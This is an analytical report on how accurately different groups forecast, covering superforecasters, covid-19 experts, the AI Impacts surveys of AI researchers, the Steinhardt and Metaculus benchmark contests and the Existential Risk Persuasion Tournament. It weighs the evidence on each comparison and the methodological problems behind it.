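In Good Judgment's longer reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler agreed that they had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They admitted that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion, but stood by the 34.7% figure as a comparison of the project's best methods with the analysts' market.

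They also offered indirect evidence about superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market the year before, so a superforecaster market might have beaten the analysts' market too. Both groups would then have used a market, so a difference in method could not explain the gap.

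The argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. It combines results from different years and different questions, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Even if the argument holds, it compares the best 2% of several thousand volunteers with analysts who hadn't been selected for accuracy. Analysts selected in the same way might have been just as accurate.

### Superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench

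In 2024, Karger and colleagues directly compared superforecasters with the public. They gave 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public 20 questions each, drawn at random from a set of 200 ForecastBench questions. Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Others came from datasets that track share prices, protests, chess ratings and the like, and these required forecasts for several dates.

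Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast. Their overall score gives equal weight to the two kinds of question, although 422 of the 498 scored forecasts were on dataset questions. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) instead pooled all 498 forecasts and compared the median with the mean.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
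| Median, dataset questions | 0.118 | 0.153 |
| Median, market questions | 0.074 | 0.089 |
| Median, equal weights | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Median, all forecasts pooled | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Mean, all forecasts pooled | 0.112 | 0.159 |

The superforecasters have the best score in every row. Using the mean instead of the median hardly changes their score but makes the public's noticeably worse. In the pooled figures, the public's Brier score is 31% higher than the superforecasters' with medians and 41% higher with means.

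The likely reason is that public surveys attract more wild answers. Suppose seven people give an event 5% and three give it 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 27.5%. If the event doesn't happen, the median scores 0.003 and the mean scores 0.076. A study that averages the public's answers can therefore make the public look less accurate than a study that uses the median, even if the forecasts are identical.

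For the market questions in the public survey, Karger and colleagues displayed the platform's latest crowd forecast next to the question. Alur and colleagues score that crowd forecast at 0.097, the public's median at 0.104 and the superforecasters' at 0.074. The public would have done slightly better by copying the crowd forecast, while the superforecasters improved on it.

But the two groups worked under very different conditions. Members of the public spent about an hour on the main survey for $10. Superforecasters had nine days and a guaranteed $1,000, with bonuses for accuracy. Halfway through, they could also read each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer extra questions. The public's one advantage was having more forecasters, with an average of 49 answering each question, compared with eight superforecasters. The experiment can't separate how much of the gap came from the superforecasters'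 skill and how much came from their time, pay and discussion.

The superforecasters' results are also getting old. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and plans a new round for autumn 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### Specialists and laypeople on covid-19

Specialists can still have a clear advantage over the public in their own field. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople in April 2020. The experts, recruited through social media, were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Each person estimated four quantities as of the end of 2020 and, for each, gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance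 of containing the answer.

The table gives each group's median estimate and, in brackets, the share of its members whose range contained the outcome. The numerate laypeople are those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
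| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

The experts were more accurate on all four questions, but they were also overconfident. Well-calibrated people would have captured three of the four outcomes in their ranges on average. The experts captured 1.8, the numerate laypeople 0.7 and laypeople as a whole 0.5. When Recchia and colleagues combined each group's ranges into a single distribution, the experts also had a better CRPS than the numerate laypeople on every question.

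The experts' advantage over laypeople varied by question. On UK deaths, the typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the typical layperson by a factor of 3.8. On infections, the factors were 3.2 and 25.5. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts did well on the two fatality rates because they already knew of early estimates. If so, part of their advantage came from knowing the current facts rather than from forecasting better.

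Three of the four questions are also related, because the researchers calculated the number of UK infections by dividing UK deaths by the estimated UK fatality rate. Their answers therefore depend on only two numbers, and an error in the estimated fatality rate would affect both the infection and fatality questions. The experts were also a convenience sample, and participants had little incentive to be accurate. Still, another UK survey, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found a similar pattern in March 2020. Healthcare workers forecast better than other people, but their estimates were inaccurate.

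The laypeople in the April survey had no forecasting record, so their poor results don't show that specialists would beat practised forecasters. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that Metaculus users outperformed infectious disease modellers on several covid-19 questions. They also describe a case in which the modellers came closer. In early May 2020, the median forecast for US deaths by the end of the year was 256,000 among a panel of modellers and 197,000 among Metaculus users. The eventual count was 379,705. The Metaculus users' 80% range of 120,000 to 460,000 was much narrower than the modellers' range of 118,000 to 1.2 million, and both contained the outcome. Which group did better on this question could therefore depend on whether forecasts are scored by the accuracy of the median or the narrowness of the range.

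## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and the proposal to test other groups

The covid-19 experts were forecasting a crisis that had already begun. In 2016, a few hundred AI researchers made much longer-range forecasts about their own field, and enough time has passed to score some of those forecasts.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the survey with academics from Oxford and Yale. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report contacting 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 (21%) took part. An AI expert in this study is someone with a recent paper at one of those conferences. Most respondents (82%) worked in universities, and their median time in the field was six years.

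Grace and colleagues cited Tetlock's finding that political experts did worse than simple extrapolation, and asked why AI researchers should do any better. One reason for hope was that progress in many technologies, such as computer hardware, has been very regular. They also noted that many of the survey's forecasts covered the next ten years, so people could eventually check them.

### The 32 tasks

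The forecasts that people can check are about 32 narrow tasks, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives in full. The tasks include folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee, writing a high-school history essay that gets high marks, beating the fastest runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, and playing new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best humans.

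Some researchers gave the number of years until each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Each researcher saw only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so the survey can't identify the best individual forecasters. As few as 24 people considered some tasks, and they were split between the two question formats, so some of the medians are probably based on about a dozen answers.

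### Levermore's score

In March 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the median answers of the researchers who had given years. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, but a laboratory might take a year to do a task that was already feasible, so he scored the forecasts for five and a half years. He then checked which tasks AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023.

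He judged that they had achieved 10 of the 32, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers had expected about nine. The table groups the tasks by the probability he assigned to them, rounded down.

| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The 90% forecast was for winning the World Series of Poker. The six surprises in the top row included transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. AI had still not achieved four of the seven tasks forecast at 50%: beating the best players at StarCraft and Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster in text and coding than the researchers expected, and more slowly in games and robotics.

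The first version of his post gave a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later, after readers questioned some of his judgements, he changed two of them, which raised the score to 0.21. He decided that AI had not beaten the very best StarCraft players after all, but that it could explain a computer's moves in a game. The StarCraft change had no effect, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The whole increase came from the other task, which had a 10% forecast, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81.

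Levermore had no other group's forecasts to compare with the researchers', so he created some from their answers. He moved all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5, and he also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks. The last column of the table uses straight lines between the years the researchers gave instead of his rounding.

| Forecasts | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
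|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled once | 0.31 | |

Levermore took these results as slight evidence that the researchers' dates were about right overall and that they knew which areas would advance fastest. The first conclusion holds only roughly, because with straight lines, moving every date by a factor of 1.2 hardly changes the score. These 32 tasks therefore can't distinguish the researchers from people who were somewhat more optimistic or pessimistic, though the results do count against someone whose dates were 1.5 times sooner.

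The shuffled score of 0.31 came from a single unlucky shuffle. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the score is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts. The researchers probably had some idea of which tasks would come first, but the evidence for this is weak.

### A simpler forecast does about as well

A constant forecast of 31%, the share of tasks that AI had achieved, is a harder baseline to beat than a constant forecast of 50%. It scores 0.215, and the researchers' unrounded score of 0.2125 is only 1% better.

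Nobody could have known in 2016 that AI would achieve 31% of the tasks, but the researchers expected it to achieve about nine. A forecaster who knew only this expected total could have given every task a 28% chance, which would have scored 0.216. So the researchers predicted the number of achievements well, but their forecasts for individual tasks barely improved their score.

This is partly because discrimination improves the researchers' score by 0.021, but miscalibration worsens it by 0.018, which nearly cancels the gain. Most of the miscalibration comes from the 24 tasks to which the researchers gave a chance of 10% or less, a quarter of which AI achieved.

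The researchers would have beaten the constant forecast by 13% under Levermore's original judgements, but he later changed his mind about one task, which removed nearly all of that advantage.

### Weak points in the scoring

Other judgements were open to dispute. Levermore decided AI could not yet write a history essay that would get high marks. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list and decided it could by 2023. If he is right, the researchers' score becomes 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from forecasting 34%, the new rate, for every task. The two graders agreed about the other 31 tasks, but they had discussed the list, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

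A larger problem is that the survey asked what was feasible, but Levermore could only check what laboratories had done and disclosed. He thought Angry Birds remained unbeaten mostly because no laboratory had seriously tried. His count of ten is therefore probably too low. Correcting it could raise or lower the researchers' measured accuracy, depending on the probabilities they had given the extra tasks.

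Levermore's rounding worsened the researchers' score on the tasks that AI achieved but improved it on some of the others. For example, they gave Angry Birds a 50% chance within four years and a 90% chance within six, and a straight line between those points gives 80% at five and a half years. Levermore's method rounds this down to 50%, so the miss scores 0.25 instead of 0.64. Across all 32 tasks the two effects roughly cancel out, and the score with straight lines is 0.216. Other curves would give somewhat different results. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that fitting a distribution to each person's three answers, and then combining the distributions, requires several judgements.

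Even a perfect score on these tasks might be only weak evidence that the researchers' forecasts for the 2050s are accurate. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

### Asking for a year or a probability

The two question formats should give matching answers. If the median researcher thinks a task has a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, the median probability for ten years should be 50%. But for composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, researchers who gave years said the chance would reach 50% in ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at only 27.5%.

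For 15 tasks, the researchers who gave years put the 50% point at exactly ten years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years below 50% for seven of these tasks, at 50% for five and above 50% for three, so the effect is common but not universal. Over all 32 tasks, the answers in years imply that about 18 would be feasible by 2026, while the answers in probabilities add up to about 13.

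AI Impacts had found the same tendency when it tried most of the questions on paid online participants, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the results from both. If a study asked experts for years and superforecasters for probabilities, readers could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the groups.

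Changing the description of the event has an even larger effect. The survey asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. But in 2016 it was 77 years later, and AI Impacts has found a large gap in later surveys too.

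| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The difference is most striking for the near future. Among researchers asked for probabilities in 2016, the median answer was a 10% chance of machines that could do every task within 20 years, but only a 0.01% chance of machines that could do every occupation. Alexander suggests that many respondents had never thought about these questions before and made up an answer on the spot, which would make them sensitive to small changes in wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, also lists wording among the well-documented problems of expert surveys, along with samples that may overrepresent optimistic researchers.

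### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had taken part in 2016. By Alexander's count, six tasks had come earlier than the median 2016 forecast and six had come later or were overdue. He had been impressed by the 2016 answers, but the 2022 answers changed his mind.

Some 2022 forecasts gave future dates for things AI had already done. The median respondent expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, but Alexander's judges agreed that an AI system called Pluribus had met it in 2019 by beating leading poker players. Respondents also gave 2025 for grouping unfamiliar images and for writing simple Python code, both of which the judges dated to 2021.

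The respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't include tasks AI had already achieved, and so imagined a stricter standard. Alexander therefore looked at tasks that were still undone when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and the judges ruled that it achieved five of them. The median forecasts for these five ranged from four to ten years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a similar check by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which included the history essay and easily searchable factual questions.

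One product was responsible for all five of these bad misses, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. Alexander also writes that AI mastered nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. No task could have been late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024. A better reason for concern is that, for eight of the nine, respondents had put the chance of AI mastering the task by the time it happened at less than 10%.

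Alexander thinks people name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved by three years. It would not have moved if people had kept to their 2016 dates, and would have moved by six years if they had kept giving the same number of years. In 2016, a forecast of six or seven years for a moderately hard task happened to land close to the arrival of ChatGPT, while a similar answer in 2022 was badly wrong.

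New information should also change forecasts, so the three-year shift doesn't prove that respondents were guessing. Some dates instead moved earlier, by 29 years for proving publishable mathematical theorems and by 24 for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. But the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Together with the shuffling result, this suggests that AI researchers are poor at judging which tasks AI will achieve next, even when they are about right on the total number.

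### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

The original survey closed on 28 June 2016, so its ten-year forecasts came due in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a score yet. Levermore's rule allows a laboratory one more year to do what was feasible, so the check would take place in mid-2027.

That check should need much less rounding. Researchers who gave probabilities answered for exactly ten years, and for 24 of the 32 tasks, one of the median answers in years is also ten years. But 15 of those 24 are 50% forecasts, which score 0.25 whether or not AI achieves the task, so the total number of tasks achieved will be more informative. A total of about 13 would mean that the answers in probabilities were closer, while about 18 would mean that the answers in years were closer. A much higher total would mean that both sets of researchers were too cautious.

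Scorers can use the later surveys in the same way. The questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are almost identical to the earlier ones, so scorers could compare forecasts made in different years for the same task. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that the 2,778 respondents gave several milestones, including building a payment-processing website, at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028.

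AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the most recent survey, conducted in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the survey went to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of 10%. The article adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journals from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Researchers at these companies may know the most about what is coming, so a poor score for the survey wouldn't show that they forecast badly.

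### Levermore's proposal

Levermore ended his post by asking for detailed forecasts on AI developments from political pundits, technical experts and professional forecasters, so that researchers could compare the groups' accuracy. The survey couldn't provide this comparison. He also thought the questions should be about whether something had happened, because this is easier to judge than whether it was feasible.

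He suggested starting with the EA community and collecting forecasts immediately, to have more data in ten years. He proposed testing whether its average member might forecast better than the average AI expert, but gave no evidence that this was so.

Existing records can't settle how the groups compare in accuracy, because the groups have answered different questions. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The platform's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. The margin may be smaller on AI because AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or because Metaculus chose harder questions about it. Nobody had asked the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys those questions.

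For a fair comparison, all the groups need to forecast the same events at the same time. Anyone answering the 2016 survey's questions in 2023 would have an advantage over the original respondents, because they already knew about ChatGPT.

They also need questions with clear answers. Suppose EA members and AI experts forecast whether AI will achieve each of 32 tasks, and their forecasts differ on only one. The EA members give that task a 50% chance and the experts give it 10%. If the judge rules that AI has achieved it, the EA members' average Brier score is better by 0.0175. If the judge rules that it hasn't, the experts' average is better by 0.0075. The ruling on a single disputed task, like the one that changed Levermore's score, could therefore decide which group looks more accurate.

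## Benchmark forecasting contests, 2019 to 2023

Levermore and Alexander disagreed about whether AI could write a good history essay because the 2016 survey left the standard open to judgement. Forecasters can avoid most such disputes by predicting scores on an AI benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run new systems on well-known benchmarks and publish the results, so a contest organiser can ask forecasters to predict the best published score on a certain date and look it up then. Scores also change quickly enough for organisers to check forecasts after a year or two.

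A system can score well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research in which the language model GPT-4 could guess missing answer options 57% of the time on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 may therefore have seen some of the questions in training. This matters less for comparing forecasters, who only had to predict the published score.

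These contests took place before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and AI systems have since become too capable for the benchmarks to measure well. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then reached the high 80s, so their scores barely distinguished them. The contests show how well people forecast AI in those years, but forecasters may have learned from their mistakes since.

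### The first round of Steinhardt's contest

The research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest in August 2021. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the contest, which ran on Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate forecasters with money. Participants gave a probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt compared several groups' results in a post, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

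The first benchmark, MATH, consisted of competition problems for which a system had to produce its own answers. The second was MMLU, the third tested video recognition, and the fourth tested whether a system could still recognise images altered to fool it. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years. With 60 to 70 participants, this averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast.

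| Benchmark | Target date | Forecast made | Hypermind forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | June 2022 | August 2021 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust image recognition | June 2022 | August 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH | June 2023 | August 2021 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | June 2023 | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
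| MATH | June 2024 | August 2021 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| MATH | June 2025 | August 2021 | 52% | At least 69.6% |

The last two results are lower limits, because a record score can't fall. By June 2023, AI had already passed the MATH score forecast for 2025.

In 2022, the results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so one unexpected improvement could cause both misses, and the chance of missing two or more is therefore higher than 5%. Progress on robust image recognition was slower than forecast.

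Google released the 50.3% result on MATH, from a language model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If Google had waited until 1 July, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The forecast of 21% for 2023 would have been far too low either way.

Steinhardt considered whether Hypermind's forecasters had done a poor job, because the prizes were small and the interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good record and interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Its members could enter any distribution they liked, and the score AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. Small prizes and a restrictive interface therefore can't fully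 explain Hypermind's error.

Steinhardt suspected that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse. No researchers had registered forecasts, so he relied on conversations and on his own surprise in 2021, when Hypermind forecasters predicted a score above 50% on MATH by 2025.

A survey from late 2019 provides some formal evidence on researchers, though about different questions. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. Their forecasts implied that 1.65 of the milestones would happen by January 2022, and one did. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it gives no sign that researchers generally underestimated progress. However, the one milestone that AI reached, beating a human standard on Atari games, came sooner than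 they expected. Five or six months before the announcement, they gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2024.

### The second round

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. He later compared them with the Metaculus crowd forecast from the same day and with Hypermind's forecast, which closed on 14 August.

| Forecaster | MATH (result 69.6%) | MMLU (result 86.4%) |
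|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Result at his 41st percentile | Result at his 66th percentile |
| Metaculus | Similar to Steinhardt, slightly higher | Similar to Steinhardt, slightly higher |
| Hypermind | Result inside a narrower range | Result far above its range |

A result at the 41st percentile means Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to that score or a lower one, so his median was slightly too high. His MMLU median was too low by a larger margin. He ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself because it had expected a little more progress. He judged Hypermind's MATH forecast the best, but ranked Hypermind last overall because its MMLU forecast was far off.

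Hypermind's forecasters should have had an advantage, because they had four more weeks of news and could read Steinhardt's forecasts. He had written that their median forecast for MMLU, then 72.5%, looked too low. He estimated that developers could reach 74.2% just by combining Minerva's mathematical training data with the more efficient training of another model, Chinchilla. A forecaster who followed AI research closely could have made the same calculation.

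Steinhardt also checked his reasoning. He had listed several ways developers might improve on MATH and thought they could easily add 14 points to the record, but it rose by about 19. He had identified most of the causes but forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger.

His ranking is weak evidence because it covers only two questions, and Hypermind's last place depends on one of them. He also judged the forecasts by eye, without calculating a score such as the CRPS, and his own forecasts were among those he ranked.

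Hypermind's website may have caused some of its trouble. One participant recalled that the site displayed current scores next to the questions, and suspected that this led uninformed forecasters to guess too low. The same participant declined to forecast MMLU because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Some people who work with AI companies have information that other forecasters can't get, so a contest needs a rule for them.

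Steinhardt's full ranking placed domain experts and then superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between himself and Hypermind, although these two groups had predicted benchmark scores for 2024, not 2023. The RAND Corporation's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, concludes that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. The evidence can't support this, because Steinhardt had only informal conversations with researchers to go on in the first year and formal forecasts from a different set of people in the second. He thought experts might do better when they had to write down numbers for a small reward, and that the experts who chose to register forecasts might be more accurate than the rest.

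Nobody appears to have published a similar ranking for 2024 or 2025. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) attracted 60 forecasters and closed in June 2025, but the platform lists it as waiting to be resolved. In August 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether this should count, since many mathematics competitions ban calculators. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a separate survey, which collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people.

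### Were Hypermind's forecasters superforecasters?

RAND's review calls the Hypermind group "superforecasters", a label that Steinhardt had used in his ranking and defined loosely as generalists with a strong forecasting record. Lu (2025) notes in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that "Superforecaster" is a registered trademark of Good Judgment. Hypermind is a different organisation.

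Anyone could enter Hypermind's contest, so its participants weren't superforecasters in the usual sense. Steinhardt called one of them, Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, but Lifland replied that he wasn't one in the trademarked sense. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland reports finishing 70th of 146 in the 2022 contest, even though he and the crowd both missed badly on two questions.

Some other participants may have been superforecasters, but nobody has reported their results separately. Hypermind's poor MMLU forecast is therefore evidence about a paid crowd of volunteers. Steinhardt later said that these forecasters hadn't seemed very good at AI questions, or else hadn't tried hard enough.

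### The Open Philanthropy tournament on Metaculus

Open Philanthropy had already commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on a larger set of AI questions in 2019. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists a $50,000 prize pool and dates running from December 2020 to May 2023.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the tournament's results for Open Philanthropy. He counted 111 questions (the tournament page lists 90), of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. He used Metaculus's own aggregate forecast as it stood when each question closed.

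| Type of question | Example | Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine learning test | Too low |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics processors | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economy | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but within chance |

Prieto tested for bias by finding the percentile of each forecast at which the actual result fell. Unbiased forecasts have about as many results above the median as below it. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. He found no overall bias when he combined all the questions, because forecasts that were too low on benchmarks offset forecasts that were too high on other questions.

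One explanation is that AI was improving quickly on tests while investment, research output and economic effects grew more slowly than forecasters expected. But Prieto doubted that all the questions measured AI progress. Some concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others concerned the number of papers published over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

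The forecasts were also overconfident when they were too high. More than half of the tournament results below the median also fell below the 10th percentile, compared with the fifth expected if the forecasts were calibrated.

Prieto measured accuracy with Metaculus' version of the log score for numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero.

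He said this narrowly beat chance, and suggested that the questions might have been harder than usual or that people might have forecast them less carefully. Metaculus had already defended its record on AI against a similar criticism. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, its crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 and its own aggregate scored 0.182, both better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

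The tournament forecasts were no less accurate on questions that took longer to resolve or had fewer forecasters. But each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding people to a crowd that large may make little difference.

Metaculus looks worse in the tournament than in Steinhardt's comparison, where it came first on two benchmark questions. Open Philanthropy's questions also ran on Hypermind, so researchers could compare the two platforms on many more questions, but Prieto analysed only Metaculus.

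### An earlier group of forecasters and AI safety experts

Prieto also looked at AI questions that Metaculus had run on a separate part of its site in late 2019 and early 2020. The participants were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, who study how to prevent AI from causing harm. Of the 34 resolved questions, 23 were yes-or-no and 11 were numerical. The group averaged 1.766 on the numerical questions, well above the 0.701 from the later tournament.

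The two groups answered different questions, so their scores don't show whether selecting people with a good record or specialist knowledge helped. The Metaculus crowd averaged 0.701 on the tournament questions and 2.17 across the site, a difference of 1.47, which is larger than the 1.07 gap between the two groups. Comparing averages from different questions would also make the selected group, at 1.766, look worse than the ordinary Metaculus crowd, at 2.17.

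The range of answers that a question allows can also change the score. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 60 and 70 points on a benchmark, and the result is 65. If the question allows answers from 0 to 100, her forecast is 10 times as concentrated as an even spread over the full range, and she scores 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. If the question allows only answers from 50 to 90, the same forecast is only 4 times as concentrated as an even spread, and she scores 1.4.

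The group's forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, and its yes-or-no forecasts gave very weak evidence of underconfidence. Prieto doesn't give separate scores for the forecasters and the safety experts, so readers can't tell which were more accurate.

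## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to superforecasters and domain experts in 2022 and, unlike Prieto, scored the two groups separately. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, who forecast risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with shorter-term developments in the same fields. By mid-2025, enough of the short-term questions had resolved for the institute to compare the groups' accuracy.

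### Who took part

The original tournament report lists 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate. The other 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters. Hadshar (2023) seems to have swapped the two numbers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

The institute looked for experts in university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. An AI expert in this study is therefore someone the analysts classified as one. The experts as a whole ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology.

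About 42% of these experts had also attended an EA meetup, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. Among the superforecasters, the figures were 9% and 11%. The organisers warned that their experts didn't represent each field as a whole, and the AI experts may well have thought more about rapid AI progress than a typical AI researcher.

Dropouts made the expert group even more selective. Of the experts, 51% left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were presumably more interested in forecasting, or in the subject, than those who left.

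### Four months of forecasting and argument

The organisers asked participants for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. There were four stages, and the two groups met only in the later ones. At each stage participants could revise their forecasts, and they could win prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

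Sources differ on whether the tournament had 59 questions or 172. The larger count probably treats each target date as a separate question. For example, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* includes a question about how much money would be spent on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts about that year, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for correctly predicting their peers' forecasts. If everyone expects careful peers to arrive at the best available estimate, each participant does best by looking for that estimate too. But the method also rewards participants for predicting a bias that their peers share. For example, someone who believes a risk is 5% but expects the others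 to say 1% does best by predicting 1%.

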